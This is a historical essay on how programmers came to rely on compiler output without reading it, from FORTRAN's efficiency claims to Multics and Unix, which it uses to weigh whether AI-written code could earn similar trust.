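# How programmers came to trust compilers and what that history predicts for AI-written code

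## What a compiler does and what trusting one means

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the form in which people write and keep programs, into object code, the instructions that a computer carries out. Most software is compiled, and few programmers read the compiler's output. In the early 1950s, programmers wrote machine instructions themselves, and most doubted that a program could ever do that work well. Within a few decades, that doubt had mostly gone. Language models now write source code from requests in ordinary language, and many people predict that programmers will come to rely on this code as they came to rely on compilers. Whether the history supports that prediction depends on why programmers came to trust compilers, and understanding that requires knowing roughly what a compiler does.

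### From source code to object code

Take one line of FORTRAN, the language that IBM designed in the mid-1950s for its 704 computer:

`SUM = X + Y`

The equals sign is an order to add the values of X and Y and store the result under the name SUM. The 704 had no single instruction for this. Its memory was a row of numbered cells, and it did addition in a separate part of the machine, the accumulator. *Training Manual on Programming for the IBM 704* (Tibery, 1960) teaches mathematicians at a US Navy laboratory to add in three steps: bring the first number into the accumulator, add the second to it, and store the result in a third cell. In Tibery's example, the numbers 5 and 2 are in cells 120 and 121, and the result, 7, goes in cell 122.

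The table below puts X, Y and SUM in those same cells. One instruction differs. Tibery adds whole numbers with ADD, but FORTRAN keeps X and Y in floating-point form, each as a fraction and a power of two. The 704 had a separate instruction for adding floating-point numbers, FAD or "floating add".

| Step | Assembly language, with names | Assembly language, with cell numbers | Object code, in octal |
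|---|---|---|---|
| Bring X into the accumulator | CLA X | CLA 120 | 050000000170 |
| Add Y | FAD Y | FAD 121 | 030000000171 |
| Store the result as SUM | STO SUM | STO 122 | 060100000172 |

The two middle columns are assembly language, a notation in which each line stands for roughly one machine instruction. CLA abbreviates "clear and add". A small program, the assembler, replaces the abbreviations and names with numbers. *Coding for the MIT-IBM 704 Computer* (Helwig, Arden and colleagues, 1957) stresses that names and cell numbers lead to exactly the same values inside the machine. Names still saved trouble when a program was loaded at a different cell. One of the book's examples finds the smaller of two numbers and contains a jump to cell 55. It works if the program starts at cell 50 but fails if it is loaded at cell 100, because the jump then lands in the wrong place. If the jump uses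 a name instead of 55, the assembler works out the right cell wherever the program sits.

The last column is the object code, which follows the operation codes and word layout in IBM's reference manual for the computer, *704 electronic data-processing machine* (1955). The first four digits give the operation and the last five give the cell (120 is 170 in octal, or base eight). Each octal digit stands for three binary digits, so the machine's version of the first instruction is 000101000000000000000000000001111000. Nothing in that string marks it as an instruction. As Helwig and colleagues point out, the 704 held instructions and data in the same kind of word, and they differed only in how the machine used them.

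A compiler translates a program from a language such as FORTRAN into machine instructions. The reference manual that Backus, Beeber and colleagues produced at IBM in October 1956 defines FORTRAN as a 704 program that accepts a source program and produces an object program in machine language, ready to run. IBM's *Programmers Primer for FORTRAN* (1957) describes how an operator fed in a deck of punched cards containing FORTRAN statements and got back a second deck containing machine instructions, usually several for each statement. The operator could then run the second deck any number of times without translating the program again.

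A compiler has little to decide when it translates `SUM = X + Y`, but more when it translates a longer formula. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) gives a formula for the root of a quadratic equation in which B/2 appears twice, once squared. The compiler calculated B/2 only once, and squared it with a multiplication instead of the slower general routine for powers. These choices add up over a whole program. John Backus, who led the group, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that the object code contained jumps that matched no source statement, and that the same kind of statement could produce no instructions in one place and many scattered ones in another. A programmer could not check the object code against the source just by reading the two side by side.

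### Programming by hand in 1954

Before 1954, by Backus's account, nearly all programming was in machine or assembly language. Programmers chose the memory cells and ordered the arithmetic themselves, often on computers without the conveniences of the 704. Many had no floating-point instructions, so programmers had to track the size of every number or use a ready-made routine. Many also lacked index registers, the counters that let one instruction work through a list of numbers, so programs had to alter their own instructions as they ran. Backus (1976), in *Programming in America in the 1950s*, also describes the struggle to fit program and data into a tiny memory, and the constant search for tricks that would make a program fast enough to justify the cost of running it. For help, programmers had the machine's manual and perhaps a small library of routines.

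The MIT notes give some idea of what hand coding was like, though they date from 1957 and concern an easier machine. Helwig and colleagues first code the formula (a/b)(c/d) the obvious way, computing both quotients and multiplying them, which takes eight instructions including the final halt. They then code it as ((a/b)c)/d, which gives the same value in six. Hand coders made savings like this all day and took pride in them. The notes also use thirteen instructions for a cubic polynomial that a FORTRAN programmer could write in one line.

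People in 1954 talked about handing over some of this work, which they called "automatic programming", but the phrase covered almost anything, even an assembler that replaced names with numbers. "Compiler" was also used loosely. When Backus later reviewed papers from a 1954 symposium, he found the word applied to programs that mainly combined existing routines. At that symposium, he and his colleague Harlan Herrick, who had begun work on FORTRAN a few months earlier, said that a programmer would like to write "X + Y" and have the machine produce the machine code.

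### What "trust" means

In this report, trusting a compiler means relying on its object code without reading it. The term describes what programmers do, whatever they think of the compiler. A programmer who feels uneasy about the compiler but runs its object code unread still trusts it.

Backus and colleagues describe an early user who behaved this way. After a one-day course, the programmer wrote 47 FORTRAN statements, which the compiler turned into about 1000 instructions. The results were wrong. The programmer studied the printed results, without tracing the instructions or printing out the contents of memory, and found the mistake in one of the FORTRAN statements. Correcting the statement and recompiling fixed the problem. As far as the account shows, nobody looked at the instructions after either compilation. FORTRAN's makers chose this case themselves, and they concede that a case chosen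 that way is seldom a good measure of a system. The programmer took the step from source to object code for granted but still checked the results, which is compatible with trust in this sense.

Trusting a compiler can still mean several things. In 1954 it mostly meant trusting that the object code would be fast and small enough. Programmers had tried automatic programming systems that slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten, and Backus writes that his group thought FORTRAN would be in serious danger if its object code ran only half as fast as hand-coded programs. FORTRAN largely overcame that doubt, but fast object code can still be wrong.

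Programmers also have to trust that the object code does what the source code says. IBM began distributing the FORTRAN compiler in April 1957, and Backus reports that its developers were busy until late that summer with errors that customers sent in by telegram, post and telephone. A miscompilation is worse than an error that halts the compiler, because the compiler finishes normally and the object code silently does something other than what the source means. For example, if the second instruction in the table above began with 0400 (the code for ADD) instead of 0300, the 704 would add the two floating-point words as though they were integers, and the program would continue with a wrong SUM.

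Calling this an error assumes that somebody has settled what the source code means. For example, 12/2*3 could equal 18 or 2. IBM's primer notes that ordinary usage treats such expressions as ambiguous, and states that FORTRAN works from left to right, which gives 18. A compiler that produces 2 is wrong only because of that rule. A statement precise enough to judge output against is a specification, and nobody can determine whether a compiler is correct without one.

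Someone could also tamper with a compiler so that it produces object code its authors never intended. An episode from April 1957 shows how little people thought about this. Apparently one of the first FORTRAN card decks, about 2000 cards, reached a Westinghouse laboratory with no label and no instructions. The staff suspected that it might be the compiler they were waiting for, and got it running by guesswork. It reported a missing comma in their test program, and the program then printed 28 pages of correct results apart from some layout faults. Backus tells this as a funny story, but the staff had run an anonymous program on an expensive computer, and correct results on one test couldn't show who had punched the cards or what else was on them. A deliberate change can leave every program unaffected except the one its author cares about.

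Speed, correctness and freedom from tampering each require different evidence. Timing is enough to judge speed. Judging correctness requires a specification, and tests or proofs that compare the compiler's output with it. To check for tampering, one needs to know who has handled the compiler, or have a way to check it that doesn't depend on those people.

Trusting a compiler is different from adopting it, since people use many tools whose output they still check. On request, the first FORTRAN compiler produced the object program in symbolic form, which a programmer could read and alter. Someone might have used FORTRAN every day and still gone through that listing. Figures on how many computer centres used FORTRAN, like those from an April 1958 survey that Backus cites, therefore measure adoption but don't show how many programmers had stopped reading the compiler's output.

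Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which is a property of the tool rather than an attitude of its users. People can trust a bad tool or distrust a good one. Backus recalls early systems whose promoters credited them with an almost human understanding of what the user needed, but which on inspection performed clerical chores clumsily and with many exceptions. Anyone who relied on the publicity trusted a bad tool. The sceptics of 1954 had good reason to doubt the systems they had tried, but were too quick to doubt every system anyone might build. Both cases call for a ground for trust, meaning a fact that makes it reasonable to rely on the code without reading it, such as a low measured rate of miscompilation. The fact that everyone else has stopped reading the code is at best a hint that such a ground exists.

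### Where a language model stands

A language model is a large set of numbers that its developers have fitted to a vast amount of text and program code. Developers usually then train the model further, for instance by reinforcing outputs that pass tests. Given the beginning of a text, the model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol). To generate a program, software feeds in the request, picks a next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, often thousands of times. The pick generally involves some chance, so the same request can produce different programs. A coding agent is a language model in a loop with tools. The model's output can call for the surrounding software to edit a file or run the program or its tests. The software does so and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats until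 the model's output indicates that the task is done.

A language model's output is source code, which a compiler still has to translate. Asked for a program that adds two readings, the model may well write `SUM = X + Y`, which a compiler then has to turn into CLA, FAD and STO. Not reading a model's output is therefore different from not reading a compiler's. The programmer with the 47 statements never read the object code, but had written the source code and could go back to it to find the mistake. Someone who doesn't read AI-written code has only the request and the results to go on.

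The inputs also differ. IBM warned beginners in its primer that the 704 "can only translate what was written", and that one missing decimal point could make a statement untranslatable. A request in ordinary language can be much less exact. "Add the two readings" does not specify whether the readings are whole numbers or what should happen when one is missing, but a language model will write a program anyway, choosing some answer to these questions. This is much of what makes it useful. But no rule like FORTRAN's left-to-right rule determines which choice was right, and a person who never reads the program may not learn that there was a choice.

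People who say that AI-written code will earn the trust compilers earned are therefore implying that there will be good reasons to trust it. Which of the reasons for trusting compilers apply, or could apply, to AI-written code?

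## The FORTRAN efficiency claim and the evidence for it, 1954–1958

In 1954, programmers wanted a compiler to produce fast code, but hardly anyone expected one to. Backus (1978), in *Transcript of Presentation*, recalled that almost all programmers firmly believed no automatic system could come close to the efficiency of hand-coded programs. His group at IBM promised that FORTRAN would. FORTRAN seems to have done so for most numerical work, although there is better surviving evidence of how much programming it saved than of how fast its programs ran.

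### Why the doubt was reasonable

Most automatic programming systems available in 1953 were interpreters. An interpreter gives the programmer an imaginary computer with more convenient instructions than the real one, such as floating-point addition. Whenever the program runs, the interpreter reads these instructions one at a time and carries out each with a routine of real ones. Backus had written such a system himself, Speedcoding, for the IBM 701. Interpreters made programming much easier, but the programs ran much more slowly. Backus remembered a five- to tenfold slowdown, which may be slightly harsh, since his *Automatic Programming* (November 1958) put the slowdown for many of the early systems at two- to tenfold.

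Laning and Zierler at MIT came closer to what FORTRAN would do. Their system for MIT's Whirlwind computer was running by May 1953, and Backus considers it the first working algebraic compiler, meaning one that translates formulas written in something like ordinary mathematical notation. Variables were single letters with at most one subscript, and programmers called standard functions by catalogue number. The system turned each formula into a subroutine and stored the subroutines on a magnetic drum, because Whirlwind then had only 1,024 cells of memory. According to Backus, this made programs run about ten times slower. The best existing compiler for formulas would therefore have confirmed programmers' doubts about speed.

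The IBM 704 made the problem harder. On earlier machines, programs spent most of their time in floating-point subroutines, which hid inefficiency elsewhere. Suppose a program spends 90 seconds on floating-point arithmetic and 10 on housekeeping, such as counting passes through a loop and working out addresses. An automatic system that doubles the housekeeping lengthens the run by only a tenth, from 100 seconds to 110. The 704 did floating-point arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster. The same program would take 19 seconds on it, and doubling the housekeeping would lengthen the run by about half, to 29 seconds. The 704 also had index registers, so its hardware did most of what the interpreters had been written to do.

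In late 1954 and early 1955, Backus, Herrick and their colleague Irving Ziller gave five or six talks to customers who had ordered a 704. They hoped to collect objections and requests but got almost none. Backus thought the inflated publicity for earlier systems had made the listeners wary. They were especially unwilling to believe that the object code would be efficient, and in 1978 Backus conceded that this was "not really unreasonable". The schedule can't have helped, since the group told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and six months remained the estimate until IBM released it in April 1957.

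Most of this testimony comes from Backus, and a story of general disbelief flatters the people who overcame it. His memory was also fallible. For years he believed that FORTRAN had taken its algebraic notation from Laning and Zierler, until a letter he wrote in 1954 showed that work on FORTRAN was already under way when he heard of theirs. Some support comes from outside the group. JAN Lee, who chaired the 1978 session, admitted that he had resisted algebraic languages as late as 1959.

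Still, many people in the mid-1950s wanted automatic programming. An MIT course text, *Digital Computers Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954), lists coding, typing and debugging as essentially routine operations that a computer could in principle take over. In *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers* (1955), Hopper, who directed programming research at the Eckert-Mauchly division of Remington Rand, promoted automatic coding as a way to cut the cost of solving problems. *PACT I* (Baker, Derr and colleagues, 1956) describes an automatic coding system that IBM 701 users on the West Coast built together. Skeptics seem to have doubted mainly the quality of the resulting code.

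In a preliminary report in November 1954, IBM's group told prospective customers that a FORTRAN program would run in about the same time as a laboriously hand-coded one. Backus later wrote that this promise rested more on faith than on knowledge. In the same report, the group predicted that FORTRAN would virtually eliminate coding and debugging, which was badly wrong. The group thought FORTRAN's code had to run nearly as fast as hand-written code on virtually every job, and that customers might reject it if it ran at half speed. This guess about customers governed the whole design. The group treated the language as the easy part and put its effort into the translator.

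### One loop, two ways

The group expected the worst inefficiencies to come from finding numbers in arrays. An array is a table of numbers under one name, and A(I,J) is the number in row I and column J of array A. The 704's memory was a single row of cells, so FORTRAN laid the columns of an array end to end. In an array with ten rows, the first column fills the first ten positions and A(1,2) takes the eleventh. The distance from A(1,1) to A(I,J) is therefore

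(I − 1) + 10 × (J − 1)

For A(3,5), that is 2 + 40, or 42 positions.

Allen (1982), in *A technological review of the FORTRAN I compiler*, shows how the compiler treated a program that copies one 10-by-10 array into another. Such a program needs two DO statements, each of which repeats the lines down to a numbered statement while a variable counts up:

```
      DO 1 J = 1, 10
      DO 1 I = 1, 10
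    1 A(I,J) = B(I,J)
```

The last line runs 100 times. A literal translation would compute the distance formula twice on each pass, once for B and once for A, and so perform 200 multiplications just to find the right cells. Good hand coders avoided this by adding 1 to the previous address, since the next number is in the next position when I rises by one. This also works at the foot of a column, where I goes back to 1 and J rises. A(10,1) is at distance 9 and A(1,2) is at distance 10, so the two loops go through 100 neighbouring cells in order.

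The FORTRAN compiler's analysis detected this, and it produced the following code, which Allen, herself a compiler specialist at IBM, found startling.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| LXD ONE,1 | Put 1 into index register 1 |
| LOOP: CLA B+1,1 | Bring the next number from B into the accumulator |
| STO A+1,1 | Store it in the matching cell of A |
| TXI *+1,1,1 | Add 1 to index register 1 |
| TXL LOOP,1,100 | Go back to LOOP if the register holds 100 or less |

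The multiplications and one of the two loops are gone. The code uses a single register to address both arrays and count the passes, a technique assembly programmers used all the time. (The 704 subtracted an index register's value from the address, and FORTRAN stored arrays backwards, so counting up moved forward through the array.) A hand coder could still have done slightly better by counting down from 100, because the 704's TIX instruction lowered an index register and jumped back in one step. That would have cut the loop from four instructions to three.

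Adding a constant to the last address works only if the subscripts change by constant amounts, which can be hard to establish. *FORTRAN* (Backus and Heising, 1964) gives the example of a loop that refers to A(I,J) and also contains the statement J = J + F(K). Addition might be safe there, for instance if K stays the same throughout the loop. To find out, the compiler would have to trace every change to K and possibly look up the definition of F. There were far too many cases like this to treat them all well, so the group had the compiler use the fast method only for subscripts that a DO statement controlled. The group also limited arrays to three subscripts, because the number of cases grew exponentially with the number of subscripts.

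These decisions made the promised efficiency depend on how programmers wrote their source code. According to Backus and Heising, programmers usually got code that compared well with hand-coded work if they wrote their loops with DO statements and left unnecessary operations out of the source program. Writing the same loop with IF and GO TO statements produced slower code, as the 1954 report had warned customers.

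### Sharing three index registers

A larger program might need a dozen index quantities at once, but the 704 had only three index registers. Every time a program ran out of registers, it had to save one value to memory and load another. Robert Nelson and Ziller, who wrote the part of the compiler that handled DO loops, had planned to assign the registers too, but found that they couldn't do both well at once. Backus suggested that they produce code for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers and let later parts of the compiler fit the program into three.

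Lois Haibt wrote a part of the compiler that estimated how often each stretch of the program would run. It simulated the program, using random numbers to choose which way each branch went, and programmers could weight the odds with their own estimates. Sheldon Best's part then assigned the real registers, starting with the stretches expected to run most often and working outward. When all three registers were occupied, it gave up the one whose value the program would not need for the longest time. As far as possible, it put the saving and reloading in stretches that seldom ran. Best's rule for choosing which register to give up was later proved optimal for code without branches, though Allen notes that the proof assumes giving up a register always takes the same amount of work. Most compilers used variants of the whole method until 1980.

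All this took a lot of work to build. Three of the compiler's six sections, which dealt with loops, program flow and registers, account for about 14,000 of its roughly 24,000 instructions, according to Backus and colleagues. Alan Perlis, whose group had written a simpler compiler called IT, used to ask in his talks why FORTRAN had taken 25 man-years when one of his students had written IT in a summer. The FORTRAN group's own count was 18 man-years. The talks annoyed Backus, because IT did not optimise its object code. The analysis also took up machine time even when it did not improve the program. Backus and Heising recall a large, complicated early program with no index quantities. It took 20 minutes to compile, and for ten of them the compiler worked on the register problem without changing the program.

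### What the users reported

In the first published case, described by Backus and colleagues, a programmer spent four hours writing 47 FORTRAN statements, which the 704 compiled in six minutes. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. Assuming eight-hour days, that would be a sixfold saving in coding time. The programmer also thought a hand-coded version would not have run appreciably faster. But nobody wrote one, so both comparisons are one person's guesses. For early FORTRAN problems in general, the group estimated that coding time fell by a factor of 4 to 20, but admitted that the saving was hard to estimate accurately.

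Better figures on cost came from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract. It kept careful records of programming time and of machine time spent on debugging for many jobs in assembly language and many others in FORTRAN. Backus reported in 1958 that a debugged instruction produced with FORTRAN cost, on average, about a quarter as much as one written in assembly language. Cost per instruction could understate the expense of using a compiler that produced bloated programs, since the same total would be spread over more instructions, but Backus stated that FORTRAN and hand-coded programs for a given job were about equally long.

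A more serious weakness is that the company was comparing different jobs. If its staff used FORTRAN for straightforward calculations and kept the awkward work for assembly language, some of the saving came from the choice of jobs. Backus does not say how many jobs there were or who chose the language for each. He gives even less evidence on running speed, saying only that users "have found" that FORTRAN programs run about as fast as hand-coded ones, without naming any users or giving timings.

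General Motors was a customer and had no compiler to sell. George Ryckman supervised computer operations at its research laboratories when FORTRAN arrived. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* (1978), he cited studies from the time in which FORTRAN cut programming and coding effort by a factor of between 5 and 10, excluding problem formulation. Across a large set of programs, the overall cost of a typical programming assignment fell by 2½ to 1. This second figure includes computer time for compiling, recompiling and debugging, which helps to explain why it is so much lower, but excludes the cost of running the finished program. Ryckman was summarising the studies 21 years later and did not describe their methods. He added that direct comparisons soon became impossible because programmers with FORTRAN took on larger and more complex programs.

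By the end of 1957, FORTRAN accounted for 40% of the load on the 704 at General Motors' laboratories, eight months after the compiler arrived there. A large part of this was existing work that programmers had converted from assembly language, but more of it came from groups outside the central programming staff, who could now write their own programs. Many of these people would presumably never have hand-coded anything. Their alternative to writing in FORTRAN was to wait for one of 15 to 20 full-time programmers, so they had little reason to care whether an expert could have made the program a bit faster.

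FORTRAN spread quickly elsewhere too. An April 1958 survey covered 26 installations with a 704. More than half used FORTRAN for over half of their problems, many used it for 80% or more of their work, and almost all used it for something. By that autumn about 60 installations were equipped for it, and Backus thought FORTRAN was producing more than half of their machine instructions. The 26 surveyed were a minority of the installations, and Backus does not explain how they were chosen or who surveyed them. The survey also measured the share of problems rather than machine time, so the largest and longest-running programs, where speed mattered most, could have remained in assembly language without much effect on the figures.

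Neither Backus nor Ryckman gives timings, by IBM or anyone else, for the same problem coded both in FORTRAN and by hand. The remaining evidence is the code itself, such as Allen's loop; the statements IBM relayed from its users; and Backus and Heising's remark that the computing community inspected the object programs and found them acceptable. Allen, Backus and Heising all worked for IBM when they wrote. Still, customers' continued use of FORTRAN is strong evidence that it was not very slow, because they knew what good code looked like and could have gone back to writing it. They would surely have noticed if their programs had taken five times as long. But a program 20 or 30% slower could easily have passed as "about the same speed", and customers might have been right not to care.

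### The slowdown a computer centre could afford

Backus had proposed FORTRAN to his superiors in 1953 largely on economic grounds. He estimated that at a typical computer centre the programmers cost at least as much as the computer, and that debugging used between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If each cost $100 and debugging took half of the machine's time, programming and debugging would account for $150 out of $200, or three-quarters of the total. Backus's figure for assembly-language work in 1958 was between a half and three-quarters, and he and his colleagues had put problem preparation at about two-thirds.

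The following calculation is an illustration and does not describe any real centre's accounts. Let p be the share of programming and debugging in the total cost of solving a problem by hand coding. Running the finished program makes up the rest, 1 − p. Suppose that a compiler cuts the first part to a quarter, as at the Service Bureau Corporation, but that the finished program takes s times as long to run. As a fraction of the old cost, the new cost is

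p/4 + (1 − p)s

The compiler breaks even when this equals 1, which happens when s = (1 − p/4)/(1 − p).

| Programming's share of cost (p) | New cost at equal speed (s = 1) | New cost at half speed (s = 2) | Break-even slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.93 | 1.83 | 1.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.13 | 1.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 3.25 |

If programming is half of the cost, compiled programs can take up to 1.75 times as long to run as hand-coded ones before the centre loses money. If it is three-quarters, they can take up to 3.25 times as long. Most of the centres Backus had in mind would have gained from FORTRAN even if its code had been 50% slower, so its widespread adoption is weak evidence that it matched hand coding.

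The result does not depend much on the assumed saving. With General Motors' factor of 2½ in place of 4, the break-even slowdowns become 1.6 and 2.8. The General Motors factor also accounts for compiling, which the Service Bureau figure may not, and compiling could be expensive. The 704 took a minute to compile a program containing only the statement STOP, and after that it produced about 100 instructions a minute. Any correction required recompiling the whole program, which Ryckman found prohibitively expensive for programs of more than 300 to 400 statements. At FORTRAN's average of seven instructions per statement, each compilation of a program that size would have taken 20 to 30 minutes of machine time. FORTRAN II eased the problem in 1958 by letting programmers compile parts of a program separately.

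These numbers seem to justify Backus's fear about half-speed code only partly. Such code would have cost 13% more where programming was half of the total, but 31% less where it was three-quarters. But he may still have been right about the customers, because a centre whose 704 was already busy day and night had no time to run slower programs, even if it saved on programmers' salaries. People also judged compilers by particular programs as well as by average costs. Backus and Heising write that the group wanted to avoid embarrassing comparisons with hand-coded loops.

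Even if the older systems had saved as much programming effort as FORTRAN, they would have saved money at a fivefold slowdown only where programming made up more than 84% of the cost, and at a tenfold slowdown only above 92%. Programs needed only once did meet that condition. Bauer (1956), in *Use of Automatic Programming*, stressed that in a laboratory with many such "one-shot" problems, the time from posing a problem to getting an answer was especially important. For most other work, the older systems would have cost more than they saved.

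Computers were also getting cheaper, and Backus expected this to raise programming's share of the cost further. As that share rose, a centre could accept a greater slowdown and still save money. But for a centre whose main program ran every day for years, programming might have been only a tenth of the total cost. Code just 10% slower would then have wiped out everything FORTRAN saved, so such a centre still had good reason to pay someone to write the instructions by hand.

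## Who kept writing assembly language, and when programmers stopped reading compiled output

Programmers gave up assembly language at different times in different fields. Most scientists and engineers with numerical problems moved to FORTRAN within a few years of its release. Most operating system programmers stayed with assembly language into the 1970s, and many home computer game programmers stayed with it into the 1990s. Some programmers who no longer wrote machine instructions still read the compiler's output, so they had adopted the compiler but did not yet trust it.

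### Pride, machine time and debugging

Backus blamed much of the resistance on professional pride. Many programmers of the 1950s, he wrote, saw themselves as "a priesthood guarding skills and mysteries" that were too complex for ordinary people. They welcomed small tools that took over clerical drudgery, but derided any plan to let more people program. Backus quotes J. H. Brown and John W. Carr, who reported in 1954 that many professional users "strongly opposed the use of decimal numbers" because they did not want to turn the work over to "the uninitiated".

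Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, remembered the same attitude towards the assembler. He guessed that about 1% of the older programmers took an interest when a good one appeared for IBM's machines. The others thought it was for sissies and went on writing numerical addresses. They complained that with symbolic names they no longer knew where anything was in memory, and they pored over printed memory maps when they got them. Hamming had his own programmer write the program for their next problem in FORTRAN and, once it worked, rewrite the innermost loop in machine language if she wished. He reckoned that the two of them got almost ten times as much done as their colleagues for the same effort, though he was writing decades later and the figure is rough.

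Pride is a good explanation for opposition to decimal numbers, which took very little extra machine time, but a weaker one for opposition to compilers. Backus's main example is the neglect of Laning and Zierler's compiler, which a Navy newsletter never mentioned in its extensive reports on the uses of Whirlwind from October 1954 to January 1956. But the compiler made programs run ten times slower, which was reason enough to ignore it even for someone with no status to defend.

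*Questions and Discussion* (1960) is better evidence because it records objections as people made them, at a symposium on machine translation of human languages in Los Angeles in February 1960. The participants disagreed about whether linguists could write the programs without knowing the machine. A speaker named Mersel thought they could not. He said compilers sacrificed "a tremendous amount of efficiency" because their builders had to guess what everybody would want and provide for all of it. He also said they made debugging harder, since a programmer who worked in machine language could at least find out why the program had failed. Compilers also took too long to build, so he advised people to "use compilers, but never wait for one". He had heard that FORTRAN took about 30 man-years, while one of his own programmers, who knew no syntax, had coded a full syntactic analysis in four weeks.

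Kelly, who was developing a programming system called MIMIC, replied that researchers without tools for trying out ideas quickly would have to throw many of them away. If a better system cut the four weeks to four days, he said, even three months spent building it might be worthwhile. On those figures, it would have saved more time than it took to build by about the fifth routine. Brown, a linguist who did his own programming, responded on debugging. His system could record on tape every command it carried out, along with the contents of the main registers. When a translation came out wrong, he printed the tape and followed the steps. But a speaker named Wall pointed out that the systems he had come across used about a quarter of the fast memory, and that one from MIT would have filled all that his group could afford.

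Mersel was right about debugging in 1960. FORTRAN reported a missing parenthesis as a "nonzero level reduction", and a programmer whose compiled program failed mysteriously might have to work through instructions that no person had written. But the problem was a lack of tools, and Brown's tape showed that somebody could build them. The efficiency objection was sound for programs that ran often or barely fitted into memory, but not for an experiment that might run twice. The fear of losing control was sound wherever a language had no way to express something the hardware could do. Pride had no bearing on the quality of compiled code, but a programmer protecting a job could still be right about the machine time.

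### Operating systems

An operating system divides a computer's memory, processors and devices among the programs that use it. Any inefficiency in it affects everyone using the machine, and it has to control hardware that languages like FORTRAN don't cover. In the early 1960s most people in the field thought an operating system had to be written in machine or assembly language.

Burroughs, an American manufacturer of accounting machines and computers, disagreed. It designed its B 5000 around ALGOL, a language that an international committee had defined for describing algorithms. Clark Oliphint, who was in charge of the B 5000's first operating system, wrote in 1964 that one of the main design aims was for all programming to be in ALGOL or the business language COBOL (reproduced in a later mailing-list message, *B 5000, MCP, etc*). Burroughs wrote the operating system of the next model, the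 B 5500, in ESPOL, an extension of ALGOL that could also control the hardware. The catalogue entry for the Computer History Museum's *Burroughs B 5500 computer brochure* lists the language as ALGOL.

Bobby Creech, who worked on that system, had started as a sceptic. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *The Burroughs B 5000 Conference* (1986), a transcript of a reunion of the machine's builders, he recalls running a systems programming group for an IBM customer. He remembered FORTRAN as a 13-pass compiler in which no pass could keep up with a reader taking 150 cards a minute. It left him "appalled at the idea of high-level languages". He joined Burroughs in 1962 and worked on its ALGOL compiler, then on the disk version of the operating system. The Burroughs machines showed that an operating system could be written in a high-level language, but the company had built the hardware to suit the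 language.

Multics was a harder test. MIT, Bell Laboratories and General Electric began work on it in 1964, to let many people use one large computer at once from terminals. The computer, a modified General Electric model, had not been designed around a programming language, and the team chose PL/I, a large new language from IBM, without having a compiler for it. Fernando Corbató, an MIT professor and one of the system's designers, gave a candid account of the experience in *PL/I As a Tool for System Programming* (1969).

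The team hired a company to write a proper compiler in 12 to 18 months, but after about 24 months it no longer expected anything useful. Meanwhile, a few people at Bell Laboratories wrote a temporary compiler for part of the language. They expected to finish in six months, but needed more than 15 to make it barely usable. The work exhausted nearly everyone involved, and the temporary compiler became the project's standard one. Even so, less than 5% of the system's object code came from programs written in machine code, and Corbató thought the share would have been smaller if the compiler had arrived sooner.

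Corbató judged the compiled code about twice as bad as hand-written code, without separating speed from size, largely because the compiler optimised poorly and kept recalculating the same expressions. A good system programmer's first attempt was worse, perhaps by a factor of 5 to 10, and Corbató warned that such a factor in the wrong places "can sink the system". He blamed it mainly on programmers not realising what mechanisms a line of PL/I would trigger. For instance, somebody declared a list of 37-bit items on a computer with 36-bit words. Each item began one bit further along in its word than the one before, so the program had to piece each one together from two neighbouring words. The best remedy the team had found was to make the compiler print "IDIOTIC" in the listing.

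Corbató still preferred the compiler. Programmers produced about as many debugged lines a day in assembly language as in PL/I, so they got more done in PL/I. He expected 10 to 20% of the staff to leave every year, and their successors needed at least six to nine months of training and had to understand the code they inherited. Machine code made that harder because a reader couldn't tell which effects of an instruction the programmer had wanted and which were accidental. The operating system also used only 10 to 50% of the machine's time, which limited the effect of slow code.

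Above all, the team could redesign its programs quickly. In less than a month, one programmer working part-time reworked the program that managed the high-speed drum, cutting it from 50,000 words to 10,000. Two others spent under two months on the program for an input/output controller. They dropped perhaps 10% of its features and cut it from about 65,000 words to 30,000, and it ran five or ten times faster in critical places.

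Nobody wrote a version of Multics in assembly language for comparison, so these figures don't show what hand coders would have achieved. They would presumably have improved their designs too, but more slowly. A program that could be shortened by four-fifths in a month must also have been much longer than necessary. But Corbató's argument requires only that a better design can gain more than a mediocre compiler loses, and the figures support it, since redesign gained a factor of five or ten while the compiler lost a factor of two. He was less sure about PL/I, and wrote that he would probably use FORTRAN to meet a firm deadline.

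In 1972, Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen reported in *Multics* that about 250 of the operating system's 1,500 modules were in machine language. Most of these held data or were small routines that carried out a single privileged instruction, which only the operating system may use. Programmers had moved only half a dozen areas from PL/I into machine language for speed, and had moved several programs the other way to make them easier to maintain. A new compiler had improved performance in practically every module converted to it. But Corbató and colleagues wrote that most people building other operating systems had chosen machine language because they were unsure what they would give up by using a high-level language.

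Unix allows a rough before-and-after comparison, since Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie of Bell Laboratories first wrote it in assembly language. Thompson began rewriting it in C, Ritchie's new language, in the summer of 1972. According to Nokia, which now owns Bell Labs, he gave up, partly because C could not yet describe structured data. The archive of the Unix Heritage Society (TUHS) dates the successful rewrite of the kernel (the core of the system) to 1973, between the third and fourth editions. *A Letter from Ritchie* (Carpenter, 2023) reproduces a letter from December that year in which Ritchie told an enquirer at the physics laboratory CERN that C "generates excellent code".

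The new system was about a third larger than the old one. Ritchie and Thompson's 1974 paper, *UNIX Time-Sharing System*, calls this "quite acceptable". Ritchie and Thompson had also added major functions, including the ability to run several programs at once, so the compiler may account for only part of the growth. In *The UNIX Time-sharing System*, a retrospective first presented in 1977, Ritchie put the usual penalty for a well-written C program at 20 to 40% in size and about the same in speed, sometimes more. He called these figures guesses, but he thought a proper study would be beside the point because no result would make the group go back to assembly language.

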